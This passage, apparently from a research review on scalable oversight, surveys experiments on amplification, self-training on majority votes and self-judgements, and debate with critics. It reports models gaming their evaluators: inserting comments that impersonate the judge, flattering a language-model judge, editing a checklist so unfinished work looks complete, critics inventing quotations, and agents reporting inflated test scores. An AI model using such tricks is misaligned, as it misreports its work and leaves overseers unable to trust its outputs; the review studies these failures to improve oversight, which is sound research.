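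Another approach is to penalise work instead of rewarding delegation. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E³-ORCH*, trained a small orchestrator with rewards for correct answers, low cost and well-formed plans that could be carried out. A plan full of trivial subtasks could still earn the reward for being well formed, but it would lose reward for its cost. Without the cost reward, the system used 24 to 82 per cent more tokens and did slightly worse.

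Their orchestrator ran between 16.7 and 40.4 per cent of its subagent calls in parallel without a bonus for parallelism. The surrounding software helped by making it write a plan and by automatically running independent subtasks at the same time. Still, the result suggests that developers can avoid serial collapse without a bonus that encourages spurious parallelism.

### Which decisions do developers train?

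Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of the field, divides an orchestrator's work into five decisions:

- when to create a subagent
- which subagent should get a task
- what the agents should tell each other
- how to combine their results
- when to stop

The survey covers 84 works and other sources up to 4 May 2026. It includes methods for training the first four decisions, but none that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop. Systems usually stopped at a fixed limit or when an outside check confirmed the answer. Liu and colleagues later trained an orchestrator that decides when to finish, but they directly trained only its choice of goals and plans and left it to learn the rest indirectly.

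The decision to create a subagent is hard to train because nobody sees what would have happened without it. If the task succeeds, the subagent may have been essential or useless. This helps explain why developers use bonuses for delegating. Zhang argues that if a bonus is strong enough to get an orchestrator to start delegating, the orchestrator will learn to exploit it if it stays in place. Zhang found no principled rule for when to remove the bonus. Liu and colleagues partly avoid the original problem by returning to the same point in a task, trying different plans and comparing the results.

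Training by imitation avoids the bonus. In *AORCHESTRA*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an orchestrator to copy expert examples of delegation, and it became better at general assistant tasks. This is closer to the 2018 design, in which H′ learns to split questions by imitating H. Like H′, the orchestrator can pick up bad habits, such as creating too many subagents.

Other large developers have published much less about how they train delegation. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can run several agents in parallel, but as of Zhang's May 2026 survey, neither company had disclosed whether it trained this coordination with reinforcement learning. K2.5 was the survey's clearest public example from industry of an orchestrator trained this way.

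Zhang also lists hacks that come closer to exploiting an evaluator's judgement. Agents may write longer messages when a judge scores each message, or call tools needlessly when successful calls earn a reward. If the judge and the agents come from the same family of models, they may drift together until the judge's verdicts are barely informative. In some systems, an agent that shares a reward with others can do almost nothing and still get credit for their work.

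### From counting subagents to judging answers

Spurious parallelism does not show that a model can fool an amplified overseer. K2.5's parallelism bonus rewarded the creation of subagents, and the orchestrator could earn it without persuading anyone that its answer was good. Moonshot could also remove the bonus because it had a separate measure of performance, which for many tasks was a fixed rule that checked the result. In amplification, the overseer's judgement is the measure of performance, so developers can't remove it when a model starts to exploit it.

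The problem could still appear in amplification if developers rewarded H′ for how thoroughly it checks an answer. Suppose H′ is rewarded for each copy of the model it consults about a transit report. It could ask 20 copies to check that the columns in a table add up and none to redo the passenger forecast. All 20 checks would be complete and correct, and the report would look unusually well checked.

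K2.5 also leaves open whether an overseer is easier to exploit because it contains the model being trained. Its subagents were frozen, so they couldn't adapt to the orchestrator as it learned, whereas amplification replaces its copies after every round. OpenAI's book project was closer to amplification, because its raters relied on summaries by earlier versions of the model they were training. The project also had people who had read the whole book. If they had scored the summaries throughout training, the researchers could have seen whether the model was getting better at summarising books or only at satisfying raters who hadn't read them.

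## What happens when a model is trained on its own judgements?

People scored the summaries in OpenAI's book project, but the 2018 design for amplification leaves out most of this human scoring. Once H′ runs the team in H's place, people don't see most of the answers, and the copies of X that check an answer have the same weights as the copy that wrote it. Researchers have trained models on the models' own judgements in much simpler loops, mostly on mathematics, where they can check the judgements against known answers.

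### Do models miss their own mistakes?

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether models are more likely to accept their own wrong answers, using questions about medical images. Models judged wrong answers from six models, including their own, without being told which model had written each one. Some checkers approve almost everything and some errors are missed by almost every checker, so the analysis controlled for both. Even then, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were consistently higher when the checker had written it itself.

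The pattern is less uniform in difficult mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors in its own solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker checker, marked nearly everything as correct, whichever model had written it. All the checkers found Sonnet's errors the easiest to catch, so the writer's skill also matters.

Some of these misses have little to do with knowledge. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the same error when it came from outside. This is encouraging for amplification, because a copy that checks a report receives it as outside text. But such checking helps only with errors the model can catch, not with those caused by gaps in knowledge that every copy shares.

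### Rewarding the most common answer

The simplest way for a model to judge its own answers is by voting. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and treated the most common final answer as correct. Attempts that reached this answer received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. After one step of reinforcement learning, the updated model voted on the next batch of problems.

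Training a model on the majority answer from its own attempts can work because the majority is right more often than a single attempt. Amplification needs this kind of small gain from combining attempts. The main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, roughly doubled its accuracy on held-out competition problems at its peak, whichever of three problem sets it trained on.

| Training problems | Number | Compared with training on correct answers | With longer training |
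|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 1983–2023 | 919 | About as good | Held up for ten passes through the data |
| MATH | 12,000 | About as good | Fell after more than two passes |
| DAPO | 17,398 | Reached 75% of its final performance | Fell after 400–600 steps |

On DAPO, the hardest set, the model's accuracy collapsed just as its reward jumped to nearly the maximum. After 1,200 steps, it replied to every problem with a few random words and the answer 1. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

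The reward measures agreement, and the model can guarantee perfect agreement by giving the same answer to every question. It didn't need to persuade a judge, because nothing in this loop examines the answers themselves. Training included a small penalty for drifting from the original model, but this did not prevent the collapse.

### How a wrong majority takes over

The formula for the best trade-off between score and drift applies here too, with a score of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the others. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, write p for the majority answer's current share and get

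new share = p × exp(1/β) ÷ (p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose an answer starts with a 40 per cent share, β is 1, and drift in each round is measured from the model at the start of that round. The share then rises to 64, 83 and 93 per cent over three rounds. It rises by the same amounts whether the answer is right or wrong. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction.

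He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred. With five rewards of this general type, accuracy rose and then fell, but the failures differed. A reward for high total probability produced very short answers, because every extra word lowers the total. Two rewards for low uncertainty produced repetitive text. Even with the most stable settings the team found for voting, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

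Wrong majority votes seem to make the model's performance collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the accuracy of the labels chosen by majority vote fell steadily before performance dropped sharply, and training became stable when the experimenters used the correct answers to remove the wrong labels.

The number of training problems also mattered. Over 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 128 problems or fewer, but always saw reward hacking with 512 or more. Training on 32 problems where nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong even improved results on other tests. But training on a small set can still reduce accuracy on the questions in that set. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapted a small model to the AIME 2025 competition, where almost all its majority answers were wrong. The model's sampled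 answers to each question came to agree almost completely, and its accuracy fell to zero.

### Why every question gets the same answer

A model can come to answer 1 to every question, which a wrong majority on one question doesn't explain. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes this to competition between two kinds of learning. With N questions, learning specific to one question gets only 1/N of the training, while training on every question reinforces a tendency that affects all the answers, such as a preference for a certain number. Adding questions slows the question-specific learning and gives the shared tendency more time to grow.

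The shared tendency grows only while the model is undecided. In Ding's simplest case, with two possible answers and three votes per question, this means that the favoured answer has a share below about 79 per cent. The number of questions at which collapse begins is roughly

N = ln(1/δ) ÷ (λ² × G)

δ is the size of the random push that starts the process, λ is how strongly the shared tendency moves each answer, N is the number of questions, and G is smaller for models that start out more confident. In simulations, collapse began when λ² × N × G reached about 2.6. If a model initially gives its favoured answers a 62 per cent share, G is about 0.51, and collapse takes about 500 questions when λ is 0.1 but about 130 when λ is 0.2.

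Ding also trained a small network in which the shared tendency could be switched off. Switching it off prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. But the theory was poor at predicting which of these runs would fail, so its numbers can't reliably predict what would happen in a large language model. Its main lesson for amplification is that errors can spread beyond the questions that caused them, because the same model answers every question.

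### From votes to verdicts

Unlike a vote, an amplified overseer would read an answer and judge it. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts on answers to school mathematics problems, with no correct answer to compare against and with reasoning suppressed. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed at 20 per cent.

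The judge was already poor before training. At most 20 of the 72 points can have come from right answers, so at least 52 came from wrong ones. Zhou points out that the gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, which was 80 points here. Training widened the gap to 74 points, close to that maximum.

The wrong answers also fooled judges from the Llama and Gemma families. Requiring approval from judges in three families still let through 55 per cent of the wrong answers. This complicates the claim that an overseer is exploitable because it contains the model, since judges from other families had much the same weakness. Zhou argues that a judge who is shown an answer rates how plausible it looks. Using stronger judges or telling judges to redo the calculation did not eliminate the problem. A "de-anchored" judge, designed to remove the influence of the answer shown, approved no wrong answers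 throughout training.

A judge can also have weaknesses that don't depend on who wrote the answer. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a model to predict how software responds to an agent's actions, and a language-model judge rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The model learned to put praise into its predictions, such as a remark that the operation had succeeded with every field filled in correctly, and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions.

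As an anchor, the team added a fixed program that checks some of the predictions and that flattery can't influence. The judge's ratings are scaled to between 5 and 25 points, the program's verdict is worth 0 or 25, and the two count in a ratio of nine to one. If that means a weighted average, praise that raises all five ratings by one gains 4.5 points, while failing the program's check loses 2.5. The check could therefore carry too little weight to stop flattery by itself. The team also told the judge to compare predictable content with the real output exactly, so that praise there earns nothing, and hid the model's reasoning from the judge.

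### The essay loop of 2024

An early experiment produced a gap between scores and quality without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used one model as both author and judge. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, the judge gave scores and advice, and the author rewrote the essay. Three human graders scored each essay using the same ten-point scale and criteria as the judge.

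With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which were falling by the last round. Both the judge's and the human scores for grammar kept rising, but the human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off or fell.

Pan and colleagues suspected that author and judge exploited the same misreadings of the criteria because they were the same model, but two of their results suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only the current essay gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and human scores also depended on what author and judge had both read. It appeared when they saw the same number of earlier rounds, and was larger with three rounds than with one. It wasn't statistically significant when one saw three rounds and the other saw one. Pan and colleagues never paired two different models,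 so they couldn't measure how much the shared weights contributed.

GPT-4 had a smaller gap than GPT-3.5, which suggested that the problem might fade as models improved. Another experiment from the same year suggested the opposite. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) showed models their reward after each attempt and asked them to reflect on how to raise it. In one task, the only way to score well was to edit a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts, but did it in 2 per cent of runs with reflection. More capable models did it more often, in up to 97 per cent of runs. The two results are compatible if stronger models are better at both judging essays and finding loopholes.

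Later loops of this kind produced cruder hacks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that improved their own instructions using a judge's scores. On one set of contract-analysis tests, the agents reported 47 correct out of 47, but the same system scored 68.1 per cent in a clean environment without tools. In another case, because the judge favoured certain keywords, the optimiser rewrote the instructions so that every explanation began with a paragraph full of them.

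### Habits that self-training strengthens

Training a model on its own judgements may also entrench faults that have nothing to do with the judge. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first trained models on bad examples to give them a known fault. They then applied seven methods that teach a model to agree with itself. In one, self-refinement, the model wrote a draft, reviewed it and was trained on the revised version. In another, self-rewarding, it scored its own answer from 0 to 5 and was trained on the answer with the score in front. Both methods trained the model to imitate these texts, so neither trained it to raise its score.

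Sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a simple arithmetic problem, rose by an average of 7.8 percentage points with self-refinement and 6.0 with self-rewarding. The other methods mostly increased it too. By contrast, models that had learned to cheat on tests mostly cheated less afterwards. Africa and Mani think this is because cheating took many different forms, whereas sycophancy followed one pattern of praise and agreement that persisted through every change of wording.

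Sycophancy didn't rise when models trained on their own most likely answers without revising or scoring them. That suggests self-assessment caused the increase, but the difference was statistically clear only for another of the seven methods. Models that had already learned from human feedback were almost unaffected, so the effect is a weak guide to how finished chatbots would behave. It still matters for amplification if H′ ever asks a copy of X to confirm that a forecast looks right.

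### Where self-judging stayed stable

The most relevant success is another experiment by He and colleagues. Models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and earned rewards when they judged their own solutions correct. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit them. Their accuracy then recovered, and true performance rose throughout. Countdown solutions are easier to check than to find, because checking takes a line of arithmetic rather than a search.

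Even when answers were easy to check, success depended on the model and the wording of the request to check. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two wordings. A version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60 per cent to above 80. The verdicts also stayed far from perfect, since He and colleagues report only that verdict accuracy settled above 50 per cent.

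Voting can also be stable if something limits how much it reinforces itself. Shafayat and colleagues took the votes from the original model once and kept them fixed, which made training more stable and gave similar results. Using only the easiest third of DAPO also prevented collapse within their training budget. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) masked the words of the final answer, where most of the harmful change was happening, during training and found no collapse in ten passes. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) found that a strong enough bonus for varied answers prevents collapse, although single answers became less accurate than with ordinary voting.

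*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge's estimate of how likely an answer was to be right as the reward. Over 25,600 answers from a changing model, the average reward never exceeded true accuracy. The judge slightly underestimated accuracy, which leaves less to exploit. However, the experiment was about calibration and doesn't show that a model can be this cautious when judging its own work.

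### Would an amplified overseer do better?

None of the loops that collapsed used amplification. When 32 copies vote, each works on the whole problem without seeing the others' work. Zhou's judge had its reasoning suppressed, whereas an amplified overseer would split the question into parts and think for much longer than the model it trains.

Having a judge reason before it gives a verdict does not reliably solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges that reason first with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but often did worse when used to provide rewards during training. Making the judge larger helped, even when it was already larger than the model it was training.

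Splitting the judgement into separate criteria looks more promising. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a model wrote a reference answer to each medical question, turned it into a list of criteria and trained on scores for those criteria. For all three models tested, this worked better than a single verdict on whether an answer matched the reference, and for two of them it worked about as well as criteria written by physicians. The comparison measured how good the trained models were, so it doesn't show whether longer training would open a gap between score and quality. The essay experiment also gives some reason for hope, because copies of a model that see only fragments of a problem share less context.

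The fixed votes kept training stable because the evaluator couldn't change along with the model. But an evaluator that never changes can't learn to judge harder questions, so amplification can't rely on this protection.

Countdown suggests that an evaluator that changes with the model can still work when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. This is true of some parts of a transit report, such as whether the columns of a budget add up. But a forecast of how many people will ride the line isn't much easier to check than to produce. H′ can split the forecast many times and still end up with pieces that X judges by how plausible they look.

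## Does a trained critic protect a weaker evaluator?

Debate rewards a copy of the model for finding fault with an answer, which nothing did in the loops that collapsed. One copy writes an answer, another earns its score by persuading a judge that the answer is wrong, and the judge can be weaker than either copy. In the transit case, H would reward a copy of X for showing what is wrong with the passenger forecast, instead of asking a copy whether the forecast looks right.

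### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a simple game:

1. Two agents see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true things.
4. One agent's win is the other's loss, and both train to win.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where to go on holiday, in front of a judge. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't hear most of what could be said about either place, but the hope is that two strong opponents will find the line of argument that decides the matter. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but can count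 the score after another champion has tried to refute it.

All this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Obfuscated arguments are one way it can fail.

Christiano helped devise both debate and amplification, which are equally powerful in theory. Suppose a judge can only do quick calculations, meaning ones whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can settle questions whose answers come with a short proof, a class known as NP. With perfect debaters, it can settle everything in PSPACE, a class that is thought to be much larger and includes perfect play in many long games. Amplification reaches the same class by splitting questions repeatedly. In practice, the difference is that H, or a model that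 imitates H, picks the subquestions in amplification, while in debate an opponent picks them and gains by finding the weakest point.

Debate is mainly a way to train a model, so after training, developers can keep the first answer and skip the argument. In an early test with images of handwritten digits, a simple classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two competing agents chose which six pixels it saw. But those agents could only reveal real pixels, whereas language models can make things up.

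Training language models to debate took years to produce encouraging results. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first such training that made a judge more accurate. An earlier attempt by another researcher had shown no significant gain. Both projects used reading questions with two possible answers and told debaters to defend the wrong one half the time. These experiments could show whether debate helps a judge choose between answers, but not whether it teaches a model to give better answers.

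### Adding a critic to a judge that gets fooled

In August 2026, Brown-Cohen and Kenton's team published the Google DeepMind experiment in which a model learned to fool its judge. A second version of the experiment added a critic. Alice, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, solved competition mathematics problems, and Bob criticised the solutions. Both were the same model with different instructions, so one set of weights learned both roles. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. It could solve about 67 per cent of the problems on its own. Alice's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

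The judge read Alice's solution and Bob's criticism and decided whether her final answer was correct. It did this eight times for each solution. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

To track the judge, the researchers checked its verdicts against the true answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well someone tells right answers from wrong ones:

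MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and FN the right ones it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one that guesses has an MCC of about 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and a judge accepts 60 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.52. If it later accepts 68 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones, it accepts 93 answers instead of 70, but its MCC falls to 0.25. The team treated a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking. This also catches a judge that someone has persuaded to reject right answers.

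| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | As training continued |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Reward rose, while accuracy and MCC fell |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak, and MCC held up much longer |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the performance gap between training on the judge alone and training on true answers. That is only two percentage points, and the estimate rests on three runs without a critic, four with one and a single run on true answers. The team calculated a 99.87 per cent chance that the critic raised peak performance, but says this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

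Accuracy didn't fall, which is the more useful result because a developer without true answers to check against couldn't tell when to stop training the first model.

Without a critic, Alice used crude tricks, such as inserting comments into her solutions that posed as the judge or as Bob. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained such comments 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. She also wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps and claimed that problems were flawed. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

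With Bob present, the impersonation did not take hold. Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but the judge kept working through the mathematics step by step. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped, which often persuaded the judge. He also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, but this rarely worked.

Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge chose solutions for reasons other than correctness. When Alice had to write in short numbered steps so that the judge could check each one, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. The second result suggests that breaking solutions into smaller steps may not be enough by itself, although the judge still saw the whole solution and no one divided up the checking.

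Brown-Cohen and Kenton also found that hacks generalize easily to new problems. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, the model trained on true answers did much worse on new problems, while the model trained on the judge's verdicts lost less of its reward. They suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on nearly every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. So even a few exploitable problems in a training set could teach the model a trick that it then uses on all the others.

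### How the critic hacked the judge

These results required limiting how much Bob could write. In early runs without a limit, his criticisms grew longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge gave too much weight to length. Accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's account of the work.

Bob has two advantages. He sees Alice's solution before he writes, so he can adapt to it, while she has to prepare for anything he might say. He is also rewarded whenever the judge rejects her answer, even if it was correct. The team had told him to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when he behaved just like a Bob told to find the strongest case against Alice.

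A critic that wins too often ruins Alice's mathematics, probably because this kind of training depends on differences between scores. If right and wrong answers get nearly the same score, there is little to reinforce. The numbers below are invented.

| | Average score of right answers | Average score of wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice fools the judge | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| The critic finds real errors | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
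| The critic nearly always wins | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A dominant critic therefore does much the same damage as having no critic. Any small remaining differences may reflect Alice's style more than her accuracy.

The researchers limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. All three limits worked, although at 150 words he became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated. But some errors take more than 150 words to explain. Suppose a passenger forecast counts the same commuters twice, once as residents of a suburb and once as workers in the centre. To show this, a critic may have to trace two sets of figures to a shared source. A short limit favours objections that are easy to state, so a model could learn to make only the mistakes that are hard to explain briefly.

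Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't think Bob, the critic, has to be honest. They compare him to a highly motivated defence lawyer. Only Alice's first answer matters after training, so they see false objections as useful if they push her to write solutions that withstand any objection. This is reasonable as long as the judge can see through most of the false ones. But the same model learns both roles, and it is rewarded for bluffing when it plays Bob. The experiment didn't test whether it also bluffs elsewhere.

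The team also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Bob then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply raised her accuracy a great deal, almost to the level reached with the normal judge. Her replies were full of capital letters and accusations too, but they seem to have made the judge return to the mathematics. With the normal judge, the extra round made no difference.

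In a further test, the researchers kept Alice's solutions fixed and trained Bob with the true answers. He learned reasonably well when they rewarded him for saying correctly whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. This suggests that Bob could learn to recognise errors but had difficulty using that knowledge to influence the judge. The judge may have been too slow to change its verdicts, or its verdicts may have been too noisy.

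### Critics that attack correct answers

Brown-Cohen and Kenton contrast their findings with a parallel experiment by another team, which also had a model propose solutions to mathematics problems and a critic attack them. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the weaker of two judges was a Llama model with eight billion parameters. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout. But after about 50 training steps in the longer version of the game, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

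The critic had learned to condemn everything harshly, for example by insisting repeatedly that a solution was incomplete. In the longer game, where it spoke twice, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. These tactics swayed the weak judge. They also swayed a stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, but more slowly.

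Several differences in design could explain why the two teams saw such different things:

- **Room to argue.** DeepMind capped criticisms at 150 words or fewer. The other team allowed 768 tokens, which is more than 500 words.
- **The last word.** In the other team's longer game the critic spoke last, after the proposer's reply. When DeepMind added a third turn, it went to Alice.
- **Difficulty.** The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training, and the stronger judge could already tell right from wrong almost perfectly. DeepMind's problems left room for improvement in both solving and criticising.
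- **Time to think.** The 768-token limit also applied to private reasoning. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think the other team had to handicap its model in this way because the problems were too easy for it.

The limit on length looks like the most important of these, because DeepMind's own critic hacked the judge when it had no limit. The two experiments agree on this, but the accuracy of the answers collapsed in one and kept rising in the other. A judge that rejects most correct solutions can still train a proposer if it rejects wrong ones even more often. That may be what happened with the Qwen model, but the published curves come from a single run of each version, so the difference could also be partly chance.

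Training of this kind has a known risk of cycling instead of making progress. Irving and colleagues worried that both agents might become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to the first agent that lies again. DeepMind tested for this by having versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training compete against each other. Both improved early on and then roughly levelled off, with no clear sign of a cycle.

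### Does the critic have to keep learning?

A fixed critic would take less compute to run and couldn't learn new ways to bluff, but the model being trained can learn what a fixed critic overlooks. *RLAC* (2025) measured this on programming tasks. A critic proposed a test that it predicted a program would fail, and a separate check determined whether the program failed. The critic earned the reward if the program failed, and the model that wrote the program earned it otherwise.

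The share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent in three rounds. Its tests became minor variations on earlier ones, and the programmer learned to avoid them by writing simpler or shorter programs. A critic that trained alongside the programmer kept its rate above 39 per cent, even though its programmer ended up with fewer errors to find. That programmer passed 93.3 per cent of the final tests, against 92.1 per cent for the one trained with the frozen critic.

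In a second task, a model wrote short biographies and the critic flagged facts as wrong. With a frozen critic, the share of correct facts rose from 62 to 82.5 per cent, slightly higher than with a trained one. But this measure alone doesn't show that the model improved partly by saying less. It stated fewer correct facts than before training, while the model with the trained critic stated more.

DeepMind's early trials also found that debates with frozen outside critics did no better than training with the judge alone. A third group got a different result without training any models. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many answers to each of 28 difficult questions, then selected those a weaker judge scored highest. When the group chose from up to 20 answers using the judge's score alone, accuracy on programming questions fell as the judge's scores rose. Adding a critic removed this effect, but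 also selecting the most damaging criticisms brought no clear further gain.

These findings may be compatible. Picking the best of 20 answers is a much weaker search than a long training run, and it can't reuse a trick that worked on an earlier question. A fixed critic could be good enough for best-of-20 selection and still fail against a model that has had thousands of attempts to learn how the critic judges answers. An amplified overseer would face the longer search of a training run.

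The DeepMind result also bears on whether an overseer is easier to exploit because it contains the model. Alice and Bob had the same weights, so Bob presumably lacked the same knowledge as Alice, yet he still helped the judge. A copy rewarded for opposing the writer seems to catch some of what a copy that shares the writer's interest would miss. But nobody has yet compared Bob with an equally skilled critic that came from a different model and also kept learning. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the method needs both players to try to win. They see debate as a way to train a model that starts out reasonably well behaved, because two copies that already had goals of their own could cooperate to fool the judge.

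### Paying a model to fool its overseer

A successful experiment of this kind may only show that the model didn't happen to find the overseer's weakness. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes a stricter test, which gives the model an incentive to look for it. The model gets more reward for a high score from the flawed overseer and less for a high score from a flawless one. When the two overseers agree, its reward is the same as usual. If the model still does good work with this incentive, the oversight method is probably robust.

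The task was a simplified version of the party game Codenames, with six good words and four bad ones. The model, a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, gives a clue, and a fixed program guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue until it reaches a bad word. The true score is the number of good words guessed. An overseer that compares the clue with all ten words can calculate this score exactly, but the experimenters built overseers with known faults. A negligent overseer ignores two of the bad words. A biased one considers every word but halves the similarity between the clue and two of the bad words.

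In the version with a critic, the model lists the good words it is aiming for, and a second model names bad words that the program will guess first. The overseer only has to decide whether any of these objections is valid. The table shows the results with and without the extra reward for fooling the overseer.

| Overseer | Critic | True score, no payment | True score, with payment | Overseer right, no payment | Overseer right, with payment |
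|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | No | 3.29 | 3.29 | 100% | 100% |
| Negligent | No | 2.78 | 1.73 | 43% | 25% |
| Negligent | Yes | 2.95 | 2.87 | 91% | 91% |
| Biased | No | 2.69 | 1.46 | 41% | 22% |
| Biased | Yes | 2.60 | 2.40 | 72% | 65% |

With the negligent overseer and no critic, the payment cut the true score from 2.78 to 1.73. The overseer's score fell only from 4.22 to 4.00, so someone who relied on it would hardly have noticed the decline. An ordinary training run would have suggested a moderately inflated score without revealing how much worse the problem could get.

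The critic removed the effect of negligence entirely, but this followed from how the experiment was designed. A negligent overseer fails to check some bad words. With a critic, it no longer has to look for them, so in the program's code it is identical to a flawless overseer. The experiment does show that a critic could learn the job well enough for the overseer to be right 91 per cent of the time.

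A biased overseer, by contrast, hears the objection but misjudges it. The critic may say, correctly, that the program will guess a certain bad word first, and the overseer will disagree. In the table, the true score fell by only 0.2. But the experimenters also replaced the language model with a simple search that tried eight clues and kept the one with the highest reward. With the biased overseer and the payment, this search ended with a true score of 1.16, whether or not there was a critic. The drop in the table may therefore be small more because Llama 2 had not learned to cheat well than because the arrangement was safe.

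The distinction also applies to amplification. If H approves an invented passenger forecast because nobody looked for the calculation behind it, a critic can point out that the calculation is missing. But if H believes that new lines always attract more riders than forecasters expect, H will dismiss a correct objection that the forecast is too high. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* suggests that people with different biases could check each other, but offers no remedy for a bias that everyone shares.

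### When the judge uses the critic's advice

A good critic is useless to a judge that ignores it or believes everything it says. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model wrote answers and criticised them, and the weaker one judged whether they were correct. The study did not train the models. It compared this setup with what it calls consultancy, in which the stronger model defends its answer and there is no critic.

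They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge gains nothing by approving everything. They also examined transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done its own checking.

| Critic and judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
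| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic made a clear difference in the first three pairs and none in the last two. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first pair was 7.3 points, still well beyond chance. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats what the critic says as a claim to check. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's objection instead of testing it.

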